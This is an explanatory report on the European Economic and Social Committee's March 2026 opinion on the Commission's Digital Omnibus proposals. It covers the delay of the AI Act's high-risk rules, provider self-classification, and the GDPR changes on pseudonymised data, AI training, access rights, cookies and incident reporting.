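# The European Economic and Social Committee's 2026 opinion on the Digital Omnibus and the AI Act amendments

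## November 2025 to March 2026: the Commission's proposals and how the Committee reached its opinion

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, published two draft laws as its Digital Omnibus package. In EU usage, an omnibus is a bill that amends many existing laws at once. The first draft, COM(2025) 836 or the AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and has since become Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The second, COM(2025) 837 or the Data Omnibus, amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and several laws on data and cybersecurity. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, or the Committee), an EU advisory body of employers, trade unionists and members of other civil society organisations, adopted a single opinion on both drafts on 18 March 2026 (reference INT/1108, document number EESC-2025-03929).

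### The AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a small number of practices, sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk AI systems. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only if they meet strict duties on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The bans and the rules on general-purpose models already applied when the Commission made its proposals. Most of the rest, including the high-risk rules, was due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027.

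An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as employment and law enforcement. Recruitment software is included because it can materially affect a person's rights and opportunities, as the European Commission explained in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), its later reply to the Committee. Annex I lists existing EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and if that law already requires an outside check before sale. *Digital Package*, the Commission's questions and answers on the proposals, gives AI in a medical device as an example.

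The Act states its requirements in broad terms. It requires a system to be "robust", for example, without specifying what to test or how well the system must perform. Harmonised standards are meant to supply this technical detail. European standards bodies, here CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them must work out its own proof of compliance and risk an authority disagreeing. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often testing or certification firms, that a national authority has designated to check certain products before they reach the market. The maker of an AI-based medical device will usually need one. The maker of recruitment software can assess its own system, so it is affected much more by a missing standard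 than by a lack of notified bodies.

The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, is older and broader than the AI Act. It covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground to use such data, such as consent or "legitimate interest", which applies if the organisation's purpose outweighs the interests of the people concerned. People have the right to learn what an organisation does with their data and, in many cases, to object. Organisations must report serious data breaches to the authorities, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover. The two laws overlap when a developer trains an AI model on personal data, which is one reason the Commission presented its two drafts together.

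### The two proposals of 19 November 2025

The digital package was the seventh of ten omnibus packages that the Commission proposed in 2025. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* traces the wider programme to Ursula von der Leyen's re-election as Commission president in 2024, when many leaders in her European People's Party felt that the regulation of her first term had gone too far. The programme is meant to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, and by 35% for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The Commission repeated these targets in its announcement, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025).

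The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus mainly because preparations for applying the AI Act were behind schedule. According to the European Commission's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), the German text of the draft, member states were late in designating their authorities and assessment bodies, and harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools for high-risk systems did not yet exist. The Commission argued that going ahead without them would raise companies' costs and slow innovation. The draft therefore tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but set a final date by which the rules would apply regardless. It also extended some of the concessions for SMEs, such as simpler technical documentation, to small mid-caps (SMCs), companies somewhat larger than an SME; the Commission counted 8,250 of them. Companies would no longer have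 a general duty to ensure their staff's AI literacy, and the Commission and the member states would have to promote it instead. The Commission's AI Office would supervise many systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. From 2028 it would also run an EU-wide regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision. The Commission initially estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million.

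The Data Omnibus is broader. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* (2025), a summary of the draft, it aimed to make compliance cheaper while keeping the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. The Commission wanted to merge the EU's data rules into two main laws, the GDPR and the Data Act, which governs access to data and switching between cloud providers. It proposed targeted changes to the GDPR, including its rules on pseudonymised data and AI training. Internet users could refuse cookies with one click or set their preferences once in the browser. Public authorities could demand data from businesses only in public emergencies. Companies that now report the same cyber incident separately under several laws would send one report through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The summary estimates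 savings of at least €1 billion a year and a further €1 billion in one-off costs, for a total of at least €5 billion over three years by 2029.

Three years at €1 billion a year plus the one-off sum come to €4 billion, which is short of the "at least" €5 billion given for that draft alone. The Commission's own announcement gives "up to" €5 billion for the AI, data and cybersecurity measures in both drafts together. On either reading, the AI Omnibus accounts for less than a tenth of the money. It mattered because of its timing, since companies were preparing for August 2026.

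The Commission published a staff working document for the AI Omnibus instead of an impact assessment. It argued that the amendments were technical and implemented rules the lawmakers had already agreed on, so there were no real policy options to compare. The word "technical" fits some of the changes better than others. For example, the Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, of which it could fill 15 by moving its own staff. The Commission had still consulted widely. Three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence that autumn drew more than 513, and a separate survey of SMEs drew 106. The Commission reported broad agreement that some digital rules should be simpler to apply, and differing opinions on some of the individual measures.

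### The Committee's role

The EESC gives organised interests a formal voice in EU lawmaking. Its members sit in three groups: Employers (Group I), Workers (Group II) and Civil Society Organisations (Group III), which includes farmers, environmental groups and disability organisations. The EESC had 329 members in October 2020. According to the EESC, member states nominate them and the Council of the EU, where national governments are represented, appoints them. Most keep their jobs at the organisations they come from. Six specialist sections prepare the opinions, and the plenary votes on them.

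The treaty article behind a proposal determines whether EU legislators must consult the Committee. The AI Omnibus rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the same basis as the AI Act, as the Parliament's research service noted (EPRS, 2026). Under that article, Parliament and Council may harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market only "after consulting the Economic and Social Committee". The European Commission accordingly classified the Committee's text on both proposals as a "mandatory opinion".

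Parliament and the Council, the co-legislators, must consult the Committee, but they need not follow its advice, vote on it or answer it. Article 304 of the treaty allows them to set a deadline of at least one month and proceed without an opinion once it has passed. Any influence the Committee has comes from persuasion, timing and the joint backing of employers and unions, who rarely endorse the same text.

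### From the Council's request to the vote

The Council of the European Union did not start the formal consultation until 2 February 2026, when its General Secretariat sent two notices to the member states. Both were titled *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council* (2026), one for the AI Omnibus and one for the Data Omnibus. Governments had until 16:00 the next day to comment. If none did, the decision to consult the Committee would count as adopted.

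The Committee must have been well into its work by then, because its Section for the Single Market, Production and Consumption (INT) adopted the draft opinion on 11 February, nine days after the notices went out. The "2025" in the document number also suggests that the work started the previous year. The section's president was Emilie Prouzet of the French employers' federation MEDEF.

An industry representative and a trade unionist were responsible for the opinion, which dealt with lightening the rules for business. The rapporteur, who leads the drafting and looks for wording that the groups can accept, was Heiko Willems of Germany. *EU Whoiswho* (2026), the EU Publications Office's official directory, lists him as a member of the Employers' Group and director of the joint Brussels office of the BDI and the BDA, Germany's main industry and employers' federations. The co-rapporteur was Angelo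 Pagliara of Italy, a member of the Workers' Group who sits on the executive committee of UILTemp, the federation for non-standard workers within the trade union confederation UIL.

The EESC's one-page *Record of the proceedings* (2026) lists the opinion as item 5 on the agenda of the 604th plenary session on 18 March. The section had passed it with fewer than five votes against, and no member had tabled an amendment, so the Committee's rules allowed the plenary to skip the general discussion. The plenary unanimously decided to do so and then unanimously adopted the opinion. The record does not give the exact number of votes against in the section or the number of members who voted in plenary.

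### How much the unanimity tells

The Committee's members do not always agree about AI. An earlier opinion, *Pro-worker AI* (SOC/803), called for a new EU legal instrument to enforce dialogue between employers and unions when companies introduce AI. It also called for all workers to have the protections that platform workers have against algorithmic management, and for providers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before anyone deploys it. Members of the Employers' Group tabled a counter-opinion to replace the whole text. The Committee rejected it by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, but published it as an appendix because its rules required this for a counter-opinion that won more than a quarter of the votes cast.

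The employers had shown in that vote that they would table a rival text when they disliked an opinion enough, and that they could gather 112 votes for it. The Workers' Group could have done the same. In March 2026 nobody tabled a rival text or even an amendment, so it is fair to conclude that each group found the opinion acceptable as it stood. The opinion is therefore useful to the co-legislators as a guide to positions that organised business and organised labour would not fight each other over.

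The two sides had not necessarily come to agree about AI at work, though, because the two opinions dealt with different subjects. In SOC/803 the Committee asked for new obligations on employers, while in INT/1108 it commented on a Commission plan to ease existing ones. Members who wanted to say more about the workplace could also do so in SOC/850, a separate opinion on AI, algorithmic management and collective bargaining that the plenary adopted on the same day. The EESC's *Opinions and other works with Workers' Group members as rapporteur* includes SOC/850.

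A compromise text also does not show what each side gave up. Without amendments or a debate, there is no public record of the wording that the drafters tried and dropped. Some of what remains is hard for anyone to oppose. The first of the eight key points on the Committee's page for the opinion, the EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, is that the package should foster a digital economy that benefits "businesses, workers, consumers and society at large". Employers and trade unionists can both vote for that sentence, even if the employers expect less paperwork and the trade unionists expect a say in decisions.

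The two rapporteurs described their common text differently. In the EESC's press release, which welcomed the Commission's proposals, Pagliara stressed that workers' representatives must be involved whenever AI is introduced in the workplace. He said the Committee had asked for "a mechanism for the consultation of social partners", the EU's term for employers' organisations and trade unions. Willems wrote in a signed article published by the EESC, *Digital Omnibus*, that from the business perspective the package fell short of "the relief and clarity that companies hoped for" and was only a first step. This repeats the position of his own federation, the BDI, almost word for word; its *Omnibus for the digital acquis* has the same phrase with "industry" in place of "companies". Neither Pagliara's mechanism nor Willems's verdict is among the eight key points.

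## March 2026: what the opinion says on the AI Act and the delay of its high-risk rules

Two of the Committee's eight key points deal with the AI Act's high-risk rules. One states the Committee's position on when the rules should start, and the other covers systems that a company has itself classed as not high-risk. The Committee's press release gives its views on sandboxes, the AI Office and human oversight, and the Commission's written reply confirms some of them.

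### The Commission's timing mechanism

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's draft *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have replaced both dates. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and the duties would start six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I systems. If the decision came too late or not at all, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

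The longest possible delay was therefore 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when the rules applied to Annex III systems, because the six months would have ended after the final date.

The Commission left itself some freedom to decide which measures were adequate. They "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts when suitable standards are missing) and its own guidelines. That wording would have allowed it to start the countdown to the high-risk rules with guidelines alone.

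Each month of delay also adds to the number of high-risk systems that can stay outside the rules even after they take effect. A system already on the market when the duties start falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. The Commission's draft made clear that this applies to a whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling identical units without additional obligations. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The Committee did not raise this effect of the delay in its key points or its press release.

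### A recruitment tool as an example

The table shows when duties would start under different timetables for a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which is an Annex III use. The dates in the middle column are invented.

| Timetable | Assumption | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | None needed | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission proposal, early decision | Decision on 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
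| Commission proposal, late decision | Decision on 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Commission proposal, no decision | Standards and other support still missing | 2 December 2027 |
| Pure link to standards | Standards available on 1 September 2028 | 1 September 2028 at the earliest |

If the decision comes early, the company gets eight months more than under the original Act and has six months to work with the finished support. If it comes late, the company has only three months, because the final date overrides the six-month period. If there is no decision, the company must comply 16 months later than under the original Act but still has no standard to follow, which is the situation the Commission wanted to avoid.

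If the duties applied only once the standards were ready, the company would avoid this problem, but job applicants would not know when their protection begins, and the company would find it hard to plan. If the standards took until 2030, the duties would not apply before then.

The date also determines whether some tools ever have to comply. If the company first sold its software in November 2027, an early decision would mean it had to meet the duties from the first sale. If the decision came late, the company could keep selling the software to private employers without meeting the duties until it significantly changed the design.

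### What the Committee recommended

In its summary of the March plenary, the EESC (2026) recommended that the deadlines for high-risk duties "be aligned with the availability of harmonised standards" developed by CEN and CENELEC, and with the capacities of notified bodies. It wanted the social partners to be involved in the standards "where necessary". It gave no final date in this key point or in its press release.

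The word "aligned" fits both the Commission's mechanism, which also ties the start of the rules to support measures, and a simple link to those measures with no end date. The Commission took the opinion as support for its extension, but added in its reply that the postponement had to stay limited in time. By then, lawmakers were moving towards fixed dates. On the day the Committee voted, two parliamentary committees backed December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, in line with the Council, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* (2026).

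The Committee's conditions also differ from the Commission's. The Committee mentioned only harmonised standards, so guidelines alone would not be enough under its wording. This is better for companies that want the legal presumption that comes with following a standard, but it makes the start of the law depend on how fast the standards bodies work. "Availability" would also need a definition, because a standard gives that presumption only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which can be some time after the drafters finish.

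The Commission tried to increase the number of notified bodies rather than include them among the measures it listed for its decision. An organisation seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product safety law would need only one application and one assessment. Bodies already notified under those laws would have 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act.

The Committee's condition suits products such as medical devices, but not most of Annex III, where only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may currently need a notified body. The Committee's key point does not separate the two groups, so if it is read literally, a shortage of medical device testers could delay the rules for recruitment software. The Committee also did not say how to measure sufficient capacity.

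According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, the European Trade Union Confederation has already contributed to two of the standards, one on risk management and one on quality management. The Committee's phrase "where necessary" does not specify who decides when such involvement is needed.

### Other positions on the delay

The EU's data protection authorities were more cautious. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the AI Omnibus on 21 January 2026, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. They asked whether some duties could keep their original dates.

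Missing standards matter much more for some duties than for others, which is a fair challenge to the Committee's position. A company needs technical detail to show that its recruitment tool is robust, but an employer can tell staff that it is about to use a high-risk system on them without any standard. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to give that notice, and the Commission proposed to postpone this duty along with the rest of that part of the Act. The Committee also treated the high-risk duties as one block and did not ask in its key points for any of them to start earlier.

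DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association of Europe's digital industry, wanted the delay adopted sooner, followed by a careful review of whether the AI Act works in practice. In its February paper, *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), it urged the co-legislators to request a separate proposal containing only the postponement and to adopt it under an accelerated procedure, which would leave them time for the review. It argued that handling both together would force them to choose "urgency over quality" and lock in design flaws for years.

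The Committee shared part of this view. In its press release, the EESC stressed the importance of a timely agreement and called for further simplification through the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of EU digital law. However, it did not ask lawmakers to separate the delay from the other amendments. Separating them might also have suited people who wanted to keep the AI Act as it was, because without the August deadline they would have been under less pressure to accept the other amendments.

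Worker and consumer organisations objected to the delay itself. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, warned in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that postponement could create further legal uncertainty. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that reopening the Act would undermine the compliance work that responsible businesses had already done. Supporters and opponents of the delay both appealed to legal certainty. A later date would benefit companies that had waited for the standards, but those that had prepared for August 2026 would have spent money earlier than they needed to.

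### Systems that a provider considers not high-risk

Some systems in an Annex III field are not high-risk. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, conclude that its system poses no significant risk. The system might, for example, perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format could qualify. Annex III systems that profile people, such as software that profiles job applicants to rank them, are always high-risk under the Act.

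The provider makes this judgement itself. Under the original Article 6(4), it must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into use, and national authorities can ask to see the document. It must also register the system in an EU database, with a brief explanation of why it considers the system not high-risk.

The Commission proposed to abolish the registration and keep the documentation, arguing that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems without significant risk. But an authority can ask for a document only if it knows that the system exists, and without the register it would have to rely on complaints or its own market checks to find out. Providers also have an incentive to class borderline systems as not high-risk, since this frees them from most of the duties.

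The Committee cautiously called it "appropriate" to ensure that "appropriate transparency mechanisms" towards the competent national authorities exist when a provider classes its system in this way. It did not specify these mechanisms or ask the lawmakers to keep the register. A short notice to the authority, without any public entry, would fit its wording. The notice would inform the authority about the system, but a job applicant or trade union could not look it up.

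Others, including BEUC and AK Europa, wanted to keep the existing duty to register. AK Europa wrote that abolishing registration would remove "any protective measures" for transparency, public accountability and monitoring. That overstates the effect, because the provider would still have to document its assessment and hand it over on request. But the public could no longer see these decisions, and the Committee's proposal would not change that.

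### Sector laws, sandboxes and the AI Office

The Committee warned that overlaps between the AI Act and sector laws could cause unnecessary costs and delays. For example, a medical device maker already needs a quality management system under the medical device rules, and the AI Act requires one too. Under the Commission's draft, the maker could add the elements required by the AI Act to its existing system. A product that is high-risk under both Annex I and Annex III would go through the assessment procedure in its product law.

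The Committee described its approach as "simplification by design" combined with "rights by design", but did not explain in the press release what lawmakers should do differently. According to the European Commission's reply, the Committee also wanted sector rules where specific risks arise, and wanted those rules to take account of the views of social partners, civil society and others. This could make the rules fit each sector better, but each new sector rule would also have to be reconciled with the AI Act.

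The Committee supported regulatory sandboxes, and the Commission understood this to include the EU-wide one that the AI Office would run. Under the original Act, companies could also test Annex III systems in real-world conditions outside the sandboxes. The Commission proposed to extend this to AI in Annex I products, with voluntary agreements between the Commission and interested member states for sectors such as vehicles and aviation.

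The Committee highlighted the AI Office's "key role" in applying the Act consistently across member states. Under the draft, the AI Office alone would supervise systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, except for AI in Annex I products. For example, a national authority would normally supervise a recruitment tool built on another company's model, but if the model's developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise it. The Committee did not comment on this division in its press release. Its key point on Article 6(4) mentioned only national authorities, although the AI Office would supervise some of the systems concerned.

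### AI used inside companies

The opinion also touched on AI that companies use internally. The key points and the press release do not mention it, but the Commission responded to the Committee on "a simplified regulatory approach for AI used in an internal corporate environment". In his article, Willems gave "simple solutions" for internal use as one example of lighter rules for industrial and business-to-business AI.

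Willems also suggested a "corporate privilege", under which the AI Act would apply only in certain situations within a corporate group. He did not present this as a demand of the Committee, and the phrase does not appear in the key points, the press release or the Commission's reply, so it should be treated as his own idea. The Commission used the words "intra-group context" in its reply, so the opinion may have discussed corporate groups, but that does not show that the Committee asked for an exemption.

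He argued that the AI Act's protections mostly address risks from public and consumer-facing services. The Act's employment rules fit this description poorly, because an employer's use of AI on its own staff is internal by nature. The European Commission answered that the Act already leaves most internal uses unregulated. It said that recruitment systems belong in the high-risk category whether a company uses them within its group or elsewhere, because they affect people in the same way.

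The Commission has the better argument. A recruitment tool that a parent company builds only for its subsidiaries still affects applicants from outside the group. An employee whom the tool wrongly rejects for promotion is harmed just as much as if an outside company had built it. If most internal uses are already free of the Act's duties, an exemption would mainly affect the few that lawmakers chose to regulate.

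### Human oversight and workers' representatives

The Committee stressed the need for transparency, accountability and human oversight in AI systems. The AI Omnibus would keep the human oversight requirement for high-risk systems but delay it along with the other duties. By supporting later deadlines, the Committee accepted that employers could use some recruitment tools for longer before the Act required human oversight.

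Pagliara called for involving workers' representatives, with full respect for their consultation rights. This goes further than Article 26(7), which requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives about a high-risk system but not to ask for their views. He also mentioned a separate consultation mechanism that, by his account, the Committee asked the Commission for, but he did not describe how it would work. It could give unions and employers' organisations a say in EU guidance without giving a works council any new right in its own company.

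The Committee was more specific in SOC/850, its opinion of the same day on AI at work. Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, requested the opinion, and Nicoletta Merlo of the Workers' Group was the rapporteur. The EESC's *Zusammenfassung der verabschiedeten Stellungnahmen* (2026) gives the key points in German. In them, the Committee called for structured cooperation between the AI Office, the Commission and the social partners. It also backed Parliament's request for the Commission to review existing law on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, and to propose an EU law on the subject based on the results. The new law should avoid duplicating existing ones.

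In SOC/850 the Committee also called for full implementation and enforcement of the existing rules on AI at work, including those in the AI Act, but it did not say whether those rules should wait for standards.

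## March 2026: what the opinion says on the GDPR, data and deregulation

The Data Omnibus would change several parts of the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, which determines when the law applies. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, also lists changes to the rules on reusing data for a new purpose, access rights, automated decisions and breach notification. The Committee addressed the definition in its key points. It offered only general principles on most of the other GDPR changes, both there and in its press release.

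### The definition of personal data

Pseudonymised data is personal data that can be linked to a person only with additional information kept separately, such as a list matching codes to names. In EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether such data is still personal for a company that doesn't have the list. Spielmann (2025), the Court's Advocate General (an independent adviser) in the case, describes the dispute in *Conclusions de l'avocat général*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors in a compensation procedure. It passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, but had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that this broke the data protection rules for EU institutions.

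The Court ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data is personal data for a holder who can reasonably identify the people concerned, but not necessarily for others. The Board had the names, so it had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The Commission wants to write its reading of the case law into the GDPR. Under its draft, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by the means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal data for that organisation merely because someone who might later receive it could identify the person.

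In its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* (2026), the German trade union confederation DGB argued that the part about later recipients contradicts the ruling. It cited paragraph 85 of the ruling, under which pseudonymised data counts as personal unless one can rule out that third parties will link it to individuals, for example by matching it with other data they hold.

Suppose a delivery company records its drivers' trips, replaces the names with codes and sends the file to an analytics firm. The table shows when the file is personal data.

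| Who holds the file | Who can identify the drivers | Under the Court's ruling | Under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery company | The delivery company, which keeps the list of names | Personal data | Personal data |
| Analytics firm | Only the delivery company | Not personal data for the firm | Not personal data for the firm |
| Analytics firm that may pass the file to a data broker | The delivery company and the broker | Personal data, as the DGB reads the ruling | Not personal data for the firm |

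If the file is not personal data for the analytics firm, the firm needs no legal ground to use it and does not have to answer the drivers' requests. The drivers can still turn to the delivery company. But if the analytics firm later buys location data showing where each van is parked at night, it may be able to work out who drives each one, and the GDPR would then apply to the firm as well.

The DGB also warned that companies could take data out of the GDPR's scope by pseudonymising it once, even if another organisation could reverse the process. This overstates the effect on the company that pseudonymises the data, because it normally keeps the list linking pseudonyms to people and so stays bound by the law. The warning applies better to the analytics firm, which doesn't hold that list.

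In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion on the Data Omnibus, following their January opinion on the AI Omnibus. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), they examined whether the proposal would simplify compliance, improve legal certainty and protect fundamental rights. Agence Europe reported that they urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition of personal data, which in their view departs from the Court's case law and "would significantly narrow the concept".

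The European Commission (2026) told the Committee that the amendment builds on established case law and keeps the highest level of protection. The Commission is right that the Court did not treat pseudonymised data as personal for every holder. But the critics have the stronger argument about data that may be passed to someone who can identify the people in it, which is common in the data trade.

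### What the Committee said about the definition

In its key points, the EESC asked for five terms to have a clear meaning in every law that uses them: "personal data", "user", "data holder", "placing on the market" and "data processing service". Most of these terms matter for the Data Act. If a farmer buys a connected tractor, for example, the farmer is the user and the manufacturer is usually the data holder. A cloud provider offers a data processing service.

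In its press release, the EESC also called for clearer rules on anonymised and pseudonymised data to support innovation, along with strong protection of personal data and respect for data minimisation, the GDPR principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs. It neither accepted nor rejected the Commission's new definition in these two texts, so lawmakers on either side could quote its call for clarity.

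Willems's position was closer to the Commission's. In his signed article, he described the proposal as adapting the definition to current case law and called clarifying when pseudonymised data can count as anonymised "critical for legal certainty and innovation". Agence Europe's *Personal data* reported that five national business federations, including his own BDI and France's Medef, welcomed the proposed GDPR amendments on the day of the Committee's vote.

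Using the same definition in every law would remove contradictions between them but would not make the definition easy to apply. The analytics firm would still have to judge what it could find out about the drivers, and a supervisory authority might disagree. The Commission proposed to set criteria itself, through implementing acts, for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations. The Committee asked for clearer rules but did not say in its key points or press release whether the lawmakers, the Commission or the data protection authorities should write them.

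The opinion's call for data minimisation also depends on how personal data is defined, because the principle applies only to personal data. If the trip file is not personal data for the analytics firm, the firm can keep all of it indefinitely.

### Personal data for AI training

The Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR that would let a company rely on legitimate interest to use personal data to develop or operate AI systems. The company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, who would have an unconditional right to object.

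The DGB saw no need for such a clause, because the Court of Justice has already accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate. It cited a case in which the Dutch tennis association had sold its members' data to sponsors (C-621/22). But a legitimate interest is only the first part of the legal test, and Article 88c would mainly give AI developers certainty on that part. The right to object would help only people who know that a developer has their data, and few people know which datasets they appear in.

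The DGB objected more strongly to a new exception for sensitive data, which includes health data and trade union membership. The GDPR generally prohibits using such data, but the Commission wanted to allow some use in developing and operating AI so that the ban would not hinder AI disproportionately. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. The DGB replied that AI training cannot justify an exception to the ban. It also criticised a related change in the AI Omnibus that would let companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this was "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary".

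The EESC mentioned neither Article 88c nor the exception for sensitive data in its press release or key points. The European Commission did thank the Committee for supporting "an appropriate framework for the use of data in the development of AI systems", but it listed this support under the AI Omnibus. Article 88c belongs to the Data Omnibus, so the remark does not show that the Committee endorsed legitimate interest as a basis for training. Willems wrote that the Commission's proposal would clarify this basis, but he did not attribute that view to the Committee. *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states later backed wider use of personal data for AI training in their October 2026 position.

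Pagliara called for "transparent governance of datasets" in the EESC's press release but did not explain the phrase. If he meant that developers should have to publish where their training data came from, this would make it easier for people to use their right to object.

### Workers' access to their data

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for a request if the person abuses this right for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal would also make it easier for organisations to show that a request is excessive. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU starts to deliver its simplification agenda for digital* described the change more broadly, as an option to refuse requests not made for data protection purposes.

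An employee may ask for working-time records to claim unpaid overtime, which is a purpose other than data protection but hardly an abuse of the right of access. Under the draft, the employer would first decide whether the request was abusive, and the employee would have to challenge a refusal by complaining to an authority or going to court. The DGB pointed out that the Court of Justice has not tied the right of access to any particular purpose. In one of the cases it cited, C-307/22, a patient wanted a copy of dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist, and the Court held that the first copy had to be free of charge.

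The European Trade Union Institute, the research centre of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), published a study of the proposal's consequences in November 2026. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports the study's conclusion that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The article gives the example of Uber drivers, who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Platform drivers need the company's data to check how it calculated their pay or why it blocked their account, so limiting access would affect them directly.

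A Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung report on workers' data rights recommends rejecting the limits and requiring every member state to apply Article 80(2) of the GDPR, which allows organisations to bring complaints without a mandate from the individuals concerned. A union could then bring a complaint against an employer without asking an employee to put their name to it.

The EESC came closest to these objections in its press release, where it stressed that personal data should be accessible for "legitimate purposes" and gave workers' rights and health and safety as examples. On that principle, an employee should be able to get the overtime records. But the Committee did not say who should have access. The phrase could cover an employee, a works council or a labour inspector, but also an employer who wants to monitor drivers for fatigue. In its key points, the Committee did not ask for the proposed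 limits to be dropped.

The Commission's proposed change to the rules on automated decisions raises a similar problem. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, but allows them when they are necessary for a contract. The Commission wanted to clarify that this exception can apply even if a person could have made the decision. The DGB rejected this because companies have until now had to consider whether a less intrusive method would do. The Committee's call for human oversight of AI systems is in line with the DGB's objection, but the Committee made it in connection with the AI Act.

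### Cookies and other consent on devices

The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a company stores information on a user's device or reads information from it. This rule is the reason for most cookie banners, but it also covers other connected devices, including cars. Besides one-click refusal and browser settings, the Commission proposed dropping the consent requirement for some purposes, such as security and a website's own aggregated audience counts. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that businesses would have to update their systems to recognise users' browser signals.

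According to Willems, the Committee wants the co-legislators to look for ways to simplify the consent rules "in low-risk contexts". Neither the key points nor the press release includes this recommendation. He gives vehicle safety and autonomous driving as examples of innovation that overly rigid rules could hinder. The sensor data these technologies use can also show where and when someone drives, so "low-risk" would need a definition. By his account, the Committee asked lawmakers only to explore options, which is much weaker than endorsing the Commission's list of exceptions.

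### Incident reports and mandatory data sharing

The Committee gave its clearest support to the single entry point for reporting incidents. It "strongly supports" a portal covering five laws: the GDPR, NIS2 (cybersecurity), DORA (the digital resilience of financial firms), eIDAS (electronic identification) and CER (critical infrastructure). If hackers steal customer data from a bank, for example, the bank may have to report the attack under DORA and the data breach under the GDPR. The Committee wanted companies to be able to reuse information they had already submitted and to report in English.

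It also attached the conditions that authorities should see only what they need for their work and that industry and the social partners should help design the pilots. Access controls matter more in a shared portal than in separate ones, because a single break-in could expose reports on the weak points of banks, hospitals and power companies.

The Commission combined the portal with changes to the reporting duty. The deadline for reporting a data breach would rise from 72 to 96 hours, according to Loyens & Loeff, and companies would have to notify the data protection authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. The portal would make reports easier to file, but the higher threshold would reduce the number that authorities receive. The Committee publicly supported the portal but did not comment on the threshold in its key points or press release.

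On the Data Act, the EESC wanted the law to force companies to share data only where strictly necessary, such as in public emergencies or to protect workers' rights and fundamental rights. The Commission would let public authorities demand data from businesses only in public emergencies, so the Committee's wording could allow compulsory sharing in more cases. RegAlert's *Opinion of the European Central Bank on the proposed Digital Omnibus regulation* (2026) reports that the bank supported the Data Omnibus overall but feared that losing access to data outside emergencies could hinder its statistical and supervisory tasks.

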